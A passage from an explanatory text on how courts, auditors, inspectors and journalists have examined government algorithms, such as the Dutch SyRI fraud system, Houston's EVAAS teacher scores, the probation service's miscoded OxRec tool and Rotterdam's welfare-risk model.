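| **Public inquiry** | A government or parliament sets it up | Documents, and witnesses under oath | Nothing, but it can recommend |
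| **Journalist or researcher** | A tip or a question | Whatever freedom of information law covers | Nothing, but they can publish |

### SyRI and the secret risk model

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch system that linked government files to find people worth investigating for benefit, tax or labour fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing. It gave a person points for each warning sign, with more for rarer signs, and marked anyone whose total exceeded a set threshold as a potential hit. Analysts removed the hits they thought mistaken. The ministry then filed a "risk report" on each remaining person, which it could keep for two years without telling them.

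The ministry decided in 2017 to keep the risk models secret, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*. A year later, the responsible state secretary advised against a parliamentary motion to publish the algorithms or have experts audit them, because offenders might adapt their behaviour. Civil society groups sued in 2018, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them.

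The State told the judges that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but it would not show them the model, so The Hague District Court (2020) could not tell whether this description was correct. The court considered whether the law contained enough safeguards to justify such an intrusion into private life, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects, and found that it did not. Nobody outside the government could verify the warning signs or rule out that the system treated poverty or a migrant background as a sign of fraud. The State confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts".

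The judges ruled that the sections of the law on SyRI had no binding effect. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, and Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The ruling was narrower than Privacy First's claim that the government had to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis. The judges accepted that risk profiles can be lawful and left in place a separate section that lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud. They also refused to order the State to disclose the models, partly because the claimants could ask for them in an administrative court.

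The claimants won without anyone finding out how well SyRI identified suspects. The ruling matters for other systems because the court held the State's secrecy against it. In Gothenburg, by contrast, where the city also withheld its code, the court expected a parent to prove what was wrong with the code.

### The Houston teachers' case

A federal judge in Texas reached a similar result in 2017. The Houston school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a commercial program from the software company SAS, and could dismiss those with low scores. The program predicts pupils' scores from their earlier test results and attributes the difference between the predicted and actual scores to the teacher. If a class is predicted to average 70 and averages 74, the teacher gets credit for the extra 4 points (the real calculation is far more complicated).

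Teachers received their scores but not the code and data they would have needed to recalculate them. During the lawsuit, their expert saw much more of the program than any teacher could and still could not reproduce the scores. Known mistakes were also hard to correct, because changing one teacher's data would have required the district to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might have altered everyone else's score.

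Judge Stephen Smith let the case go to trial, reasoning that teachers who face dismissal need a fair chance to check the evidence against them. He did not think the teachers could force SAS to reveal its trade secrets. In his view, if a public body makes such serious decisions with a secret algorithm, the court should overturn the policy and leave the secret intact. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they cannot verify.

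After the Houston case, SAS could keep its code, but the district could no longer use an unverifiable score to dismiss anyone. That outcome is a useful answer to suppliers who say that accountability would destroy their business, and it gives buyers a strong reason to ask for access before they sign a contract. But like the SyRI judgment, the case did not establish how many of the scores were wrong.

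### Italy's teachers and Poland's judges

Some courts have made governments reveal how a system works. Italy's "Buona Scuola" reform of 2015 gave permanent posts to about 100,000 teachers on insecure contracts. An algorithm was supposed to place them according to their preferences, scores and experience. According to Huyskes, it sent many of them to schools far from the places they had asked for, often at the other end of the country, while some colleagues with lower scores and less experience got better placements.

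In 2017 an administrative court in Rome ordered the education ministry to give a teachers' union the source code. A technical report for the court, which Huyskes cites from a newspaper, called the program confusing and redundant. The program was written in two languages, one very old, and mishandled its input data. In 2019 the court ruled that leaving the decisions to an algorithm whose results no person had checked was a serious administrative flaw. Later that year Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, was more permissive. It accepted algorithms in public decisions as long as people can find out how they work, an official can confirm or reject the result, and the agency guards against discrimination.

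The rulings gave Italian law a set of principles but helped teachers less. The ministry still uses algorithms to place them, and reports of errors have continued. One teacher in the top tier told Huyskes that they got a part-time post while colleagues with lower scores got full-time ones. An interviewee at a state-controlled technology company said the case had made other administrations afraid of automation. That fear might make them test their systems more carefully, but it could also make them less willing to admit they have any.

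Since 2018, a program run by Poland's justice ministry has assigned cases to judges at random, taking their workload into account. Anyone who could influence the draw could pick a sympathetic judge for a political case. The ePaństwo Foundation, a civil society group, asked for the algorithm, but the ministry refused, saying it was technical information. In 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court held that the algorithm was public information, and the ministry published a description of it.

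Lawyers who have a description of the program can object to its rules, such as how it counts workload, but they can't confirm that it follows them. An independent reviewer would need the code and the records of past draws to check that. The reviewer could then rerun a sample of the draws, or at least check whether any judge got certain kinds of case more often than chance would explain.

### What courts miss

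Judges' questions about an automated system help only if someone in the courtroom can answer them. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about the COMPAS reoffending score, the supplier kept the weights secret, so Loomis could check the answers about himself but not how the program had turned them into a score. The court required warnings about the score and told judges to explain what else supported the sentence. Shirley Abrahamson, one of the judges, agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the majority had turned down the supplier's request to submit its own explanation. The supplier was not neutral, but the court could have appointed an independent expert to test its explanation. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017,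 so the Wisconsin ruling stood.

Judges may also defer to an agency for years. A 2024 Dutch parliamentary inquiry into the harsh approach to fraud behind the childcare benefits scandal found that the country's highest administrative court had approved the all-or-nothing recovery of benefits for years despite knowing its "disastrous consequences" (NL Times, *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"*, 2024). Parents who appealed therefore came before judges who had already accepted the rule that was ruining them. The inquiry also criticised parliament for passing poor laws and failing to correct them. By the time it reported, the families had waited many years.

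The larger problem is that most people never sue. People with a SyRI risk report usually didn't know it existed, so they couldn't challenge it. The case reached court because organisations brought it, and the judgment came nearly two years after the summons. The Hague District Court awarded the winning side €3,250.51 in costs, which can't have covered much of the cost of the work.

### Auditors who choose their own cases

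An audit office can examine an automated system without waiting for a complaint. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is not a court despite its name, began by working out what to test. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* explains that audit offices had few guidelines for this at the time. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Court of Audit published a framework that covers governance, data and models, privacy, and the management of the underlying computer systems. It also found that the algorithms it had examined "were not black boxes" and that its auditors could analyse them.

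For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it applied the framework to nine systems at nine organisations. It chose systems in current use that affected many people or carried a high risk, and made sure to include different policy areas and both simple and complex algorithms. Three met all the basic requirements, and the other six failed for different reasons:

| Result | What the systems were for |
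|---|---|
| **Met all the basic requirements** | Judging medical fitness to drive; sending traffic fines to the right address; checking benefit payments |
| **Weak general IT controls** | Awarding housing benefit; assessing state pensions; paying Covid support to businesses |
| **Failed on several points** | Forecasting crime; checking whether foreign nationals had already registered; judging passport photographs |

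The police did not check their crime forecasts for bias. The migration directorate and the identity data office had outsourced the development and running of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity data office could not verify for itself that its program assessed passport photographs correctly, so it would not have known if the program rejected dark-skinned applicants more often. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

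The auditors deliberately chose risky algorithms, so the six failures out of nine can't be used to estimate how many Dutch government algorithms are faulty. A system could also fail the audit without having made wrong decisions, since an agency with poor control over passwords may still calculate every pension correctly. The audit established that several organisations could not have shown whether their systems worked, which is more relevant to techno-blindness.

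The auditors could recommend changes but not order them. The responsible state secretary promised immediate action. The auditors called the reactions of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", according to *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The same document warns against simply switching systems off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible misuse.

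### Counting systems and testing them

The auditors then tried to count the government's AI systems. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. Of these, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended. Another 120 were in regular use, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The organisations didn't know whether the systems in use were meeting expectations in 35 per cent of cases, sometimes because nobody had set a goal in advance. They said 58 per cent of the systems they had abandoned had performed as expected or better.

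The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. They rated only 30 as high-risk, and the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) notes that they had an incentive to rate systems lower, because high-risk systems would have to meet the AI Act's strict requirements. Like the registers, the count relies on what organisations report about themselves.

British and American oversight bodies have recently counted government systems more than they have tested them. The Public Accounts Committee, the British MPs who examine government spending, reported in March 2025 that 28 per cent of central government's computer systems were outdated. It also found that by January the government had published only 33 records under its algorithmic transparency standard. The government published many more later that year, perhaps partly because of public pressure of this kind.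 In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Members of parliament and Congress can see from these figures how quickly the task of oversight is growing, but neither report was meant to establish how often the systems were wrong.

The Dutch auditors have continued to test individual systems. In 2026 they examined iTrechter, which the police use to pick out suspicious vehicles on motorways. Cameras read number plates, the program compares vehicles' movements with profiles of criminal behaviour, and officers decide which hits to follow up. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* checked the system against 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. For example, a prosecutor has to approve each profile,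 which may run for no more than a year.

Yet the police had not carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires. They also didn't record what became of the hits from the motorway team's profiles, so nobody could work out how many hits officers had followed up or how many of those had led to anything. Suppose a profile produces 1,000 hits, and officers stop 100 of the vehicles and find evidence of a crime in 10. That might be a good result, or no better than stopping cars at random, but the police can't tell without keeping the numbers.

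### The swapped formulas in the Dutch probation service

Inspectors sometimes go further and read the code. The Dutch probation service advises judges and prosecutors about suspects and offenders. For this it uses OxRec, a tool developed at Oxford University that estimates a person's risk of reoffending from 13 characteristics, including age, sex and drug use. In 2025 the justice ministry's inspectorate compared the service's software with the published formula and found three mistakes, which it describes in Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026):

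- The formulas for prisoners and for people who were not in prison were swapped. Prisoners therefore got scores that were too low, and other people got scores that were too high.
- The software treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been in prison at all. Because the formulas were also swapped, these people ended up with the right one.
- The weight for drug use was 0.512 instead of 0.571 in the formula for general reoffending, which lowered drug users' scores.

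All three mistakes dated from 2018, when the service started using OxRec. The service had also left out serious mental illness, so the tool treated everyone as if they had none. OxRec's designers had based its weights on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and when researchers tested it on Dutch offenders, it was worse at predicting who would reoffend. In a random pair of one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the reoffender had the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 75% in Sweden and 50% for guessing.

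The inspectors simulated every possible combination of answers to see how much the faults mattered. They estimated that about 21 per cent of the risk categories for general reoffending were wrong, two-thirds of them too low. For violent reoffending the figure was about 6 per cent. The estimates are not based on the files of real offenders, so the true shares may be different.

Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the service used the tool in about 44,000 cases a year, and that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". That wording is misleading, because the inspectors compared the faulty software with the tool as its designers intended it, and did not measure how often either predicted correctly. They also did not study whether the wrong scores had changed the service's advice or any court sentence. The service's director told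 Dutch television that she couldn't rule this out but thought it very unlikely.

OxRec was unusually open, since its formula was public and fairly simple. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck used the public information to warn that the tool might lead to ethnic profiling. But the swap was in the service's own software, so nobody could have found it by reading the formula. Anyone with access to the software could have entered one prisoner's details, worked out the score by hand from the formula and seen that the two results differed, but it seems that nobody did so for seven years.

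The caseworkers were supposed to be a safeguard, since they could depart from the score if they gave reasons. But the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the service didn't explain the tool well enough for them to know when to doubt it. An internal podcast told them that their own judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. The inspectors warned the service in July 2025, and it had stopped using the system by the time they published their report in February 2026. The inspection was not fully independent, because the ministry was inspecting an organisation that works for it, but the inspectors could see the program, its version history and the staff's training material, which is more access than most outsiders get.

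### What information requests can uncover

Journalists and researchers can't demand that kind of access, but they can choose a system that no auditor has examined and keep asking for documents. In 2023, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published what may be the most thorough investigation of this kind, about welfare in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model to rank about 30,000 people on benefits by their supposed risk of fraud, and investigated many of those with the highest scores. Developers had trained the model on roughly 12,700 earlier investigations. It used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' subjective impressions.

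The reporters had asked many places for such material. Rotterdam gave them its list of variables, its own evaluations and the manual for its data scientists. When they raised the possibility of suing under freedom of information law, it also gave them the trained model. They could then invent profiles, change one characteristic at a time and see how the score changed. The scores varied with age, gender, parenthood and how well the person spoke Dutch.

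This method shows how the model treats a characteristic, which the city's description of the model could not. It doesn't show whether the higher scores were wrong. To determine that, the reporters would have needed the outcomes of properly conducted investigations into a random sample of people. Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, after an outside review, so the reporters tested a system that could no longer harm anyone. They could test it only because the city was unusually open and cooperated.

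The French family benefits agency scores households, which together have more than 30 million members, to decide whom to check. Through an information request, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of two versions that the agency had used between 2010 and 2018, but not the version then in use. In the old code, a low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood raised a household's score. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France and 13 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. The code gave them evidence that SyRI's opponents had lacked, although the agency could reply that its newer model was different.

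In Italy, the activist group Privacy Network made two requests in 2022 about the algorithm that places teachers, and the ministry handed over the full documentation, including the code. Huyskes, who led the group's policy work, calls this unprecedented in Italy and suggests that memory of the scandal had made the ministry more open. Other agencies were less helpful. One important agency refused to share anything, replying that it did not use algorithms, "only computer systems".

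Huyskes also approached 35 people for interviews about automation in Italian government, and only 14 agreed. Huyskes treats the refusals as evidence that institutions hide their systems as well as failing to understand them. Some of those who refused may have been busy, or wary of an interviewer who had campaigned on the subject. But those who agreed described similar problems. Someone at the data protection authority said that agencies often cite privacy when they refuse to release an impact assessment, although they could black out the personal data. In many cases, this person said, the real reason is that they never did the assessment.
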